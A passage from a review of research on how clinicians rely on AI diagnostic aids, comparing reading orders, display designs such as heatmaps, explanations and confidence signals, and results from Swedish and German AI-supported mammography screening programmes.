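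The lay people knew less about their task than the veterinary radiologists did about theirs, which may explain why they deferred to the AI more readily. The design of the second step may also matter. Fogliato and colleagues' software kept the radiologist's own answer unless the radiologist changed it, whereas Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made the AI's answer the default. No experiment described here varied only the default. If the default matters, two products that both claim a judge-first workflow could push clinicians in opposite directions.

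Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first. They suggest using the AI as a second opinion and having another person or a committee settle any disagreements. This would at least preserve the clinician's first answer, which in their experiments was often better than the one people gave after seeing the AI's error.

Earlier experiments with lay people also had inconsistent results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Those who recorded a prediction before seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal, and their own similar experiment found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

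### Physicians who saw the AI first

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a much larger group of clinicians. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Physicians in the human-first group answered alone, then again with the AI's suggestion. Those in the AI-first group answered with the suggestion visible, then reconsidered after it disappeared. The researchers also ran a similar experiment in which 623 lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles.

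The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment. For the lay people, the estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about three percentage points. For the physicians, the difference could have been as large as nine points in one direction or five in the other.

The physicians who judged first were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by about 21 percentage points once they saw its suggestions. One of their top three diagnoses was correct in 16% of cases without AI and about 60% with it. Judging first therefore doesn't always make clinicians refuse to revise. It may have this effect mainly on specialists who trust their own reading, while physicians working outside their specialty are readier to accept help.

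Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first. They base this on the number of fully deferential participants, meaning those who were right on some images where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. The share of physicians who were fully deferential rose most, by 19 points, when the AI-first design came with explanations written by a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that physicians who saw the AI first became "noticeably more likely to defer".

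This measure is not a reliable guide to deference on such a hard task, because it does not require the physician to have given the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. If physicians ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly, about 70% to 80% of them would still misdiagnose every one of the two or three images that the AI got wrong, and could therefore count as fully deferential.

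The groups were also small. With eight combinations of reading order and explanation type, each group had about 19 physicians if the researchers divided them evenly, so a 19-point increase would amount to three or four people. Among lay people, the share who met the definition rose by an average of 8 points when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant after adjustment for other differences between participants.

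The physicians' poor unaided accuracy also weakens the study's conclusion that they resisted the AI's errors. Wrong suggestions barely reduced their accuracy, but it was already too low to fall much. A similar experiment with experienced dermatologists would be a better test, because they could diagnose most of the images on their own and wrong suggestions might lead them away from correct answers.

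### Second readers and concurrent readers

Detection software acts as a second reader when it shows its marks only after the clinician has read the case. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested this arrangement with 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and small ones are easy to miss on an X-ray. The physicians read 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. For each X-ray, they recorded whether they suspected a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's marks and answered whether they would order a CT scan.

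Physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" in 339 readings of X-rays that showed a subtle one. After seeing the AI's mark, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these readings (62%). This is strong evidence that correct marks can keep much of their benefit when physicians judge the X-ray before seeing them.

The form of the second question may have helped. The veterinary radiologists had to reverse a diagnosis to accept a flag, but the physicians in Cırıl and colleagues' study only had to request another test, which they could do without deciding that their first reading had been wrong. A breast radiologist might also find it easy to act on a late mark if they could send the disputed case to a colleague.

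The AI was right on all 20 X-rays, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. Physicians who accepted every mark without thinking would have produced even better results. The survey's answer options were also confusing, and about 30% of the paired answers were logically inconsistent, such as recording a pneumothorax and then answering that the AI had led the physician to drop the CT scan. The 62% figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often physicians would respond.

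AI software used during the reading does not always have much influence either. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found that radiologists' ratings were about as consistent with an AI aid as without it. Individual readers' agreement with themselves had a kappa of 0.58 with the aid and 0.57 without it, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Residents gave somewhat higher likelihood scores when they used the AI, but the overall rating categories did not change significantly. In an earlier experiment with the same software, Winkel and colleagues found that agreement between different readers rose from 0.22 to 0.36.

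Concurrent readers in the veterinary experiment agreed with one another slightly more than judge-first readers did (0.55 compared with 0.49), but they also followed more of the AI's errors, so greater agreement is not necessarily an improvement. This matters in screening programmes where two people read every mammogram, because a second reader is most useful when they don't repeat the first reader's mistakes. If both see the same AI marks from the start, they may miss the same unmarked cancer.

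Clinicians do not always defer to an opinion they see first. In the experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. The radiologists making the final decision seem to have questioned the AI more than they questioned a colleague. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

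Although the radiologists were sceptical of the AI, their final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI gave more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. The radiologists would have had to reject even more of its wrong opinions to make up the difference.

### Written reasons and required searches

Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping concurrent reading, which the radiologists in their study preferred, and adding a review step for important disagreements. If a radiologist disagreed with a high-confidence AI result about a critical finding, the software could require a written explanation or a second radiologist's opinion.

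Either rule would add work only when a reader rejects the AI's advice, so a busy reader could avoid that work by agreeing, even when the AI is wrong. Either rule might therefore reduce under-reliance, which is a problem for good aids, while making over-reliance worse. Xu and colleagues propose the opposite check, a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion substantially changes a clinician's first assessment. This would catch some changes for the worse, but it requires a recorded first answer and would discourage clinicians from accepting correct advice.

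*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends an independent first reading, marks that the pathologist can switch on and off, and a record of every time the pathologist overrides the AI. The record could help a hospital find correct marks that its pathologists tend to reject. But it would leave out cases where the pathologist accepted a wrong result, so the hospital would also need to review a sample of cases where the pathologist agreed with the AI.

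Written reasons are poorly suited to preventing omission errors, because when the AI leaves a lesion unmarked, the clinician has no mark to explain. A more direct remedy is to require clinicians to search the whole image before they can close the case. A judge-first workflow appears to do this, but it works only if clinicians cannot record an answer without searching.

The form used by the veterinary radiologists shows how hard this is to enforce. Every finding started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist had ruled out a finding or just left the default. A hard stop, like those in some prescribing software, could require an active answer for each finding, but that would mean 33 answers per image. Requiring active answers only for the few findings or regions where an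 aid most often misses lesions would take less time.

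## Experiments on what the screen shows

Designers can also change the information clinicians see with each case without changing the order of work. Researchers have tested colour signals, heatmaps, written reasons and boxes around suspicious areas. Some of these make clinicians more accurate when the AI is right. There is much less evidence that they help clinicians notice when it is wrong, and some seem to make wrong advice more convincing.

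### A colour signal for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a display designed to reduce over-reliance. Seventy-two physicians with training in language models diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

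One group saw the recommendations alone. For the other group, the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva republishes under the same title, describes two additions that appeared whenever a physician opened the AI panel:

- A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. It was the same for every case.
- A red, orange or green signal showed how much confidence the recommendation for that case deserved.

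The researchers had three language models from different companies rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaged the ratings to set the signal's colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A single low rating could therefore turn the signal red. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75%.

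The group with the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the physicians without knowing which group each was in. The result is encouraging, but the interval is wide and the paper is a preprint, released before peer review.

The abstract gives one score for all six cases, without separate results for wrong and right recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three cases where the AI was wrong, physicians did about 15 points better on those. But a gain of 20 points on the wrong recommendations and a loss of 5 on the right ones would produce almost the same average. If that second pattern held and the AI erred in 5% of cases instead of half, the display would lower physicians' average score by almost 4 points.

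The trial also cannot show which addition helped, because one group had both the accuracy line, which is in effect a written warning, and the colour signal, while the other had neither. A one-off statement about accuracy had some effect in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, so the text could account for part of the gain. Separating the two effects would require four groups: neither addition, the text alone, the colour alone, and both. Even then, the effects would be hard to separate completely, because the accuracy figure also sets the boundary between red and orange.

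The colour signal may also have been unusually good in this trial. It was a second opinion from three models, two of them from companies other than ChatGPT's maker. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted, but they may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes if they tend to make the same ones.

### Heatmaps and biased predictions

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. In principle, a clinician who sees that the AI relied on an irrelevant part of the image can reject its answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

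The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure, using the medical history, test results and a chest X-ray. They diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows the changes from that baseline.

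| AI predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and even that gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A useful benefit is still possible, but the experiment gives little reason to expect heatmaps to remove most of the harm.

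The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model biased toward predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The bias should have been fairly easy to see because the model's heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Jabbour's explanation, quoted by the university, is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before it can help them. They have to know that the colours show what influenced the AI, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and then discard the prediction. A written warning depends on a similar chain of steps. A subtler error would be even harder to catch, because a heatmap centred on the right part of the lung does not show whether the AI has interpreted that part correctly.

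Heatmaps added little in another imaging task. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

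### Written reasons and citations

Language models can give reasons in words, which clinicians may find easier to judge than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked without AI. The rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

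| Format | AI correct | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed correct diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges appear because the researchers separated sound explanations from faulty ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

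Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. That fits the comparison with the list of five, but not the comparison with a single diagnosis, where radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with either format. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the advantage probably came from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this in a statistical model, but they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

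The figures for wrong advice are also limited, despite the 101 participants, because the AI erred on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and these cases differed partly between formats. Radiologists who independently reached the same wrong diagnosis were also counted as having followed the AI.

The result for the list is still worrying, because listing alternatives seems like a sensible way to keep clinicians thinking. The researchers suggest that five named options can look complete, so a physician chooses among them and stops considering others. This is probably less of a problem for a detection aid that marks one region at a time, but it could matter for one that marks several and so seems to have covered the whole image.

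Citations can have an even more lopsided effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a preprint, 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. They also rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When they judged that at least one did, physicians who had been wrong switched to the model's correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. But physicians who had been right kept their answer when the model was wrong only 35% of the time if they judged that at least one source supported the model, compared with 92% if they judged that none did.

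If the citations caused both changes, they would improve accuracy only when the AI was right in more than about 57% of the disagreements in which either the physician or the AI was correct. The citations may not have caused all of the change, because the comparison depends on which sources physicians judged to be supportive. A wrong answer plausible enough to have a supporting source would probably persuade people even without the citation.

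The experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, so it could not detect this problem.

Explanations have had mixed effects across clinical experiments. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. This count does not account for the studies' sizes or the differences between their tasks, but it suggests that adding an explanation does not reliably reduce over-reliance.

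### Marking the place or showing a similar case

A local explanation is about the case in front of the clinician, such as a box around the shadow that led the AI to suggest pneumonia. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general. One version shows a typical image of pneumonia with a note that the AI found the new X-ray similar to it.

Local explanations have done better than global ones so far. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which they led to better performance. The advantage came when the AI's advice was correct, and there was no clear difference when it was wrong. In another study, local explanations led clinicians to agree with the AI more, which is not clearly a benefit, since the AI can be wrong.

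This is probably because a local mark, such as a box, is easier to check than a similar past case. To use a past case, a clinician has to compare two images and work out which resemblances matter. But a box may also make clinicians feel justified in accepting advice quickly, so it could make correct advice easier to use without reducing over-reliance.

The two kinds of explanation may also expose different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed users of an AI that assessed how far a cancer had spread. Explanations that marked lesions on the scan let users verify individual lesions, but did not show how the AI had combined its findings into a stage. Users most trusted an explanation closer to clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use. Marks on individual lesions seem the better choice for a detection aid, because its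 output is mostly a set of locations, but they cannot explain why the AI left a lesion unmarked.

### A box around the suspicious region

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested a box in a task much closer to using a detection aid. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the result aloud.

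The AI's results were the same in all three sessions. It labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The sessions differed in whether the AI drew a box around the region it flagged as suspicious and in whether the experimenter said the AI's result would stay in the patient's record.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "Abnormal" |
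|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results clearly made the radiologists perform worse, whatever the display. Adding a box around the areas the AI flagged reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, a statistically significant change. It also reduced unnecessary scans, but not significantly. When the AI correctly flagged a cancer, radiologists were more likely to catch it if the display included the box.

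The box seemed to help the radiologists when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong, as designers would hope, but there are good reasons to be cautious. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, so the figures for missed cancers come from about 20 readings per session, and the improvement amounts to two or three readings. The session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so they may have become better at reading these images or more used to AI that was sometimes wrong.

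It is also odd that a box would reduce this kind of error, because the AI drew boxes only on X-rays it called abnormal, so it drew none on the four cancers it missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more energy to search the unboxed ones. That is possible, but radiologists could equally treat a missing box as further evidence that an X-ray is normal. An experiment that varied the order of the sessions and tracked how thoroughly radiologists searched the unboxed X-rays would help decide between these explanations.

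### Keeping the AI result in the record

The comparison between keeping and deleting the AI's result is fairer, because the researchers varied which of these two sessions came first. When radiologists believed the hospital would keep the result, they sent 86.0% of the healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly labeled "Abnormal" for a CT scan, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. This difference was statistically significant, although it amounts to only about two of 40 readings. They also missed more cancers when they believed the result would be kept (33.0% compared with 26.7%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

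Bernstein and colleagues think that disagreeing with the AI feels riskier when there will be a record of it. If the radiologist is wrong, the patient's lawyer can point out that the AI was right. The participants faced no real legal consequences, so the effect could be larger in a hospital.

Later research on mock jurors suggests that this worry is reasonable. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes two groups, of 652 and 682 people, who read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found an abnormality that the radiologist missed.

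Deleting AI results, however, would make it much harder for a hospital to discover which lesions its aid tends to miss. Keeping the results for quality checks but outside the patient's record might preserve some of the benefits of both deleting and keeping them, though the law may not allow a hospital to keep them out of a lawsuit.

### False discovery and false omission rates

Another option is to show the AI's error rate next to its output. Two rates are especially relevant because they give the share of results like the one on the screen that are wrong: the false discovery rate for positive results and the false omission rate for negative results.

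The juror research tested how knowing an AI's error rates affects people judging a radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed a brain bleed, half the participants sided with the patient. Brown University reports that this fell to one-third among those who knew the AI's false omission rate. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggested that people expect AI to be more accurate than it is, and that error rates correct this expectation. The jurors did not read scans, so these results do not show whether radiologists would catch more errors if they saw the same figures. At most, radiologists who expected jurors to see the figures might feel freer to disagree with the AI.

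The rates could even have the wrong effect on radiologists in screening. In the earlier hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer. The aid misses 12 of those cancers and wrongly marks 5% of the healthy women.

- The aid marks 545 women, of whom 497 are healthy. Its false discovery rate is 91%.
- It leaves 9,455 women unmarked, of whom 12 have cancer. Its false omission rate is about 0.13%.

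Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "91% of marks are wrong" may start dismissing marks, including the 48 correct ones. A reader who sees "0.13% of unmarked examinations contain cancer" has little reason to search an unmarked image carefully, although the aid misses one cancer in five. The figures also depend on how common cancer is. If half the women had cancer, the same aid would have a false omission rate of about 17%, so makers could not copy the rates from a reader study onto a clinic's screen.

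### When a confidence score helps

A confidence score can vary from mark to mark, whereas an error rate is the same for every marked image. But the score helps only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong.

Suppose an aid makes 100 marks, 80 right and 20 wrong, and labels 25 of the 100 "low confidence". The reader accepts the other 75 without checking and inspects the 25 closely, deciding correctly on 80% of them. The benefit of the label then depends entirely on how many of the 20 wrong marks receive it.

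| Confidence signal | Right marks labelled low | Wrong marks labelled low | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower when the AI is wrong | 10 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90 |
| Unrelated to errors | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 80 |
| Higher when the AI is wrong | 23 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 77 |

In the first row, the reader accepts 75 high-confidence marks, of which 70 are right, and decides correctly on 20 of the other 25. In the second, the reader does no better than someone who accepts all 100 marks. In the third, the signal leads the reader to check marks that were mostly right already and to accept 18 of the 20 wrong marks without checking them.

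A confidence score can also be accurate on average without helping readers find the aid's errors. If this aid printed "80% confidence" beside every mark, the figure would be right, because 80 of the 100 marks are correct, but readers could not use it to tell which 20 are wrong. Makers who want to show that a score reduces over-reliance therefore need to report how it differs between right and wrong marks, as well as whether it matches the aid's overall accuracy.

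Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty, which the reviewers interpret as possible automation bias. In the other, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, while non-experts did not. These results fit the prediction that a high certainty score makes an error more persuasive, but two studies are too few to establish it.

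Low scores on false marks can help readers, as they may have helped those in Taib and colleagues' study. Missed lesions are harder to address because they have no mark to score. An aid could score the whole examination instead, but that score could falsely reassure the reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a woman whose mammogram showed calcifications that turned out to be ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The AI would not have recalled her, and its prediction counted as "certain".

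## Evidence from screening programmes and hospital software

Studies in Swedish and German breast screening programmes found more cancers with AI than without it, using workflows that hid the AI's marks until the radiologist had read the images. Neither study compared its workflow with another way of using the same AI, so the results do not show that hiding the marks reduces over-reliance. In a more direct test of a forced step, a near-hard stop in prescribing software greatly changed what clinicians ordered but delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

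### Computer-aided mammography in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998 with a labelled judge-first workflow, in which radiologists were to read the mammogram unaided, then turn on the marks and look again. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that US centres came to use CAD for almost three-quarters of screening mammograms.

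Large cohort studies found little benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD). Fenton and colleagues studied 222,135 women at 43 centres, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that with CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. That fall in specificity means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that introduced CAD, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

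The extra false alarms are to be expected if radiologists used CAD as labelled, because marks that appear after a full reading can prompt them to recall more women. The lack of extra cancers detected is harder to explain. CAD may have marked few cancers that radiologists had missed, or radiologists may have dismissed the correct marks along with the many false ones. Or some radiologists may have turned on the marks early and searched less carefully, missing about as many additional cancers as the marks helped them find. Comparing mammograms read with and without CAD can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show when each radiologist turned on the marks.

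Other research was more favourable. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a scoping review, cites a systematic review in which most studies found that a single reader caught more cancers with CAD, though recalls also rose. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) concludes that screening programmes could not justify the older software, given its false positives and costs, and that newer AI seems to perform better. CAD's history therefore shows that a label telling clinicians to judge first does not guarantee better decisions, but it is weaker evidence of how the same workflow would perform with a more accurate aid.

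### How radiologists read with AI in Sweden and Germany

Lång and colleagues' trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. AI-supported reading had five steps:

1. The AI scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists. The others went to one.
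3. The radiologist saw the risk score in the worklist and on the image monitor, then read the images without the AI's marks.
4. If the score was 8 or more, the radiologist turned on the marks and looked again.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The researchers also instructed radiologists to recall women whose risk scores were in the top 1%, unless the AI's finding was an obvious false positive.

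This is only partly a judge-first workflow, because radiologists see the risk score before they read the examination. Lång and colleagues chose this order deliberately to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected that radiologists who knew the risk would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But if an examination with cancer gets a low score, the radiologist may become less suspicious when more suspicion would help, and most such cases have no second reader to catch the error.

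Germany's PRAIM study was observational and covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a programme in which two radiologists read every examination independently. Each radiologist could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI support. Reading with that viewer worked as follows:

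1. The AI tagged a little over half of all examinations "normal" in the worklist.
2. The radiologist read the images without marks and judged whether they were suspicious.
3. If the radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and showed the suspicious region. The researchers call this alert the safety net.
4. The radiologist accepted the alert and changed the assessment, or rejected it.
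5. If either radiologist considered the examination suspicious, both discussed it with a head radiologist, and the group decided whether to recall the woman.

PRAIM's software enforced the order of reading more strictly than MASAI's. In MASAI, the marks were hidden at first and radiologists were instructed to wait before viewing them, but they could turn them on themselves at any time. PRAIM's software showed the marks only after the radiologist gave an answer that conflicted with the AI's rating.

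### Detection, recall and workload

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results for all the women in MASAI in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The PRAIM figures below come from a statistical model that adjusts for radiologists' choice of when to use AI.

| Measure | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
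|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 21 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Both studies found a statistically significant increase in cancer detection and no statistically significant difference in recall. MASAI is the stronger evidence because it was randomised. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI used in PRAIM, also co-wrote that study.

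MASAI's radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44%, mainly because most examinations in the AI group needed only one reader. PRAIM kept two readers, so it did not measure a comparable saving. Its radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, but this may be partly because normal examinations are easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues also estimate a 57% saving if nobody read the examinations tagged "normal". The AI would then decide those cases alone, so no clinician could over-rely on it.

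The latest follow-up of MASAI covers interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not substantially worse. This is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers.

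Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared during follow-up. Some might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

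### When radiologists and the AI disagreed

Radiologists in MASAI often rejected the AI's strongest warnings. The AI placed 655 examinations in the top 1% of risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false positives. In Lång and colleagues' earlier report on the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls in the AI group by 35%.

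These figures show that the radiologists did not simply defer to the AI's flags. Judging whether the rejections were wise would require a count of the cancers later diagnosed in the women whose flags the radiologists dismissed.

Radiologists might also defer more to an aid as they get used to it. Lång and colleagues warn that good results with AI could lead to over-reliance over time. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust may help explain why the advantage in cancer detection rose from 20% in the first report to 29% in the full trial. Subtracting the first report's figures from the full results gives a rough estimate of how recalls changed. Radiologists recalled about 40% of the women in the top 1% of risk who were screened after the first report's cut-off, compared with 38.6% of those screened before it. This suggests that they did not become much more willing to follow the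 strongest flags. But they could still have come to trust low scores more, and those scores matter more for omission errors.

In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw (48%), so specialists do sometimes revise an answer they have committed to. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists who judged first changed their answers in only about 5% of disagreements. The form of the PRAIM alert may explain some of the difference. It appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, pointed to a region and required a response. Accepting it led to a discussion with colleagues, so the radiologist did not have to decide alone that the first answer was wrong.

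After radiologists accepted alerts, the programme recalled 541 women and diagnosed cancer in 204 of them (38%), more than twice the share among all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be a little too strong, since the second radiologist could have flagged some of the same women. However, 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the study's overall gain of 1.0, so the alerts could plausibly account for most of the improvement.

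Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know whether these rejections prevented unnecessary recalls or left cancers undetected. They plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

### Cancers in examinations tagged "normal"

Both programmes showed radiologists the AI's reassuring results before the reading and its marks afterwards. Reversing this order might better prevent omission errors, since automation bias is reportedly strongest when the AI classes a case as normal. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the "normal" tags may be beneficial, because it makes radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. Their published counts allow a rough test of this idea, and of whether the tags also led radiologists to miss cancers.

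| Examinations the AI rated "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers in these examinations at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. Omission errors would produce this kind of shortfall. The difference of about 16 is small compared with the 204 cancers that followed accepted alerts, so the programme could still have benefited greatly overall.

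The evidence for this shortfall is weak, because chance could just about explain it and the counts are not adjusted for differences between the groups. The recall figures also don't fit the explanation well, because radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, not fewer. But the comparison could understate the effect of the tags, because some radiologists in the control group had seen the tags in the worklist before choosing the viewer without AI.

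### Radiologists who switched viewers

PRAIM also shows that a safeguard can fail to reach the cases where clinicians need it. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The safety net's alert worked only in the AI viewer, but all the examinations that could trigger it were among those read in the usual viewer. These radiologists therefore used the AI's "normal" tags without its protection against missed cancers.

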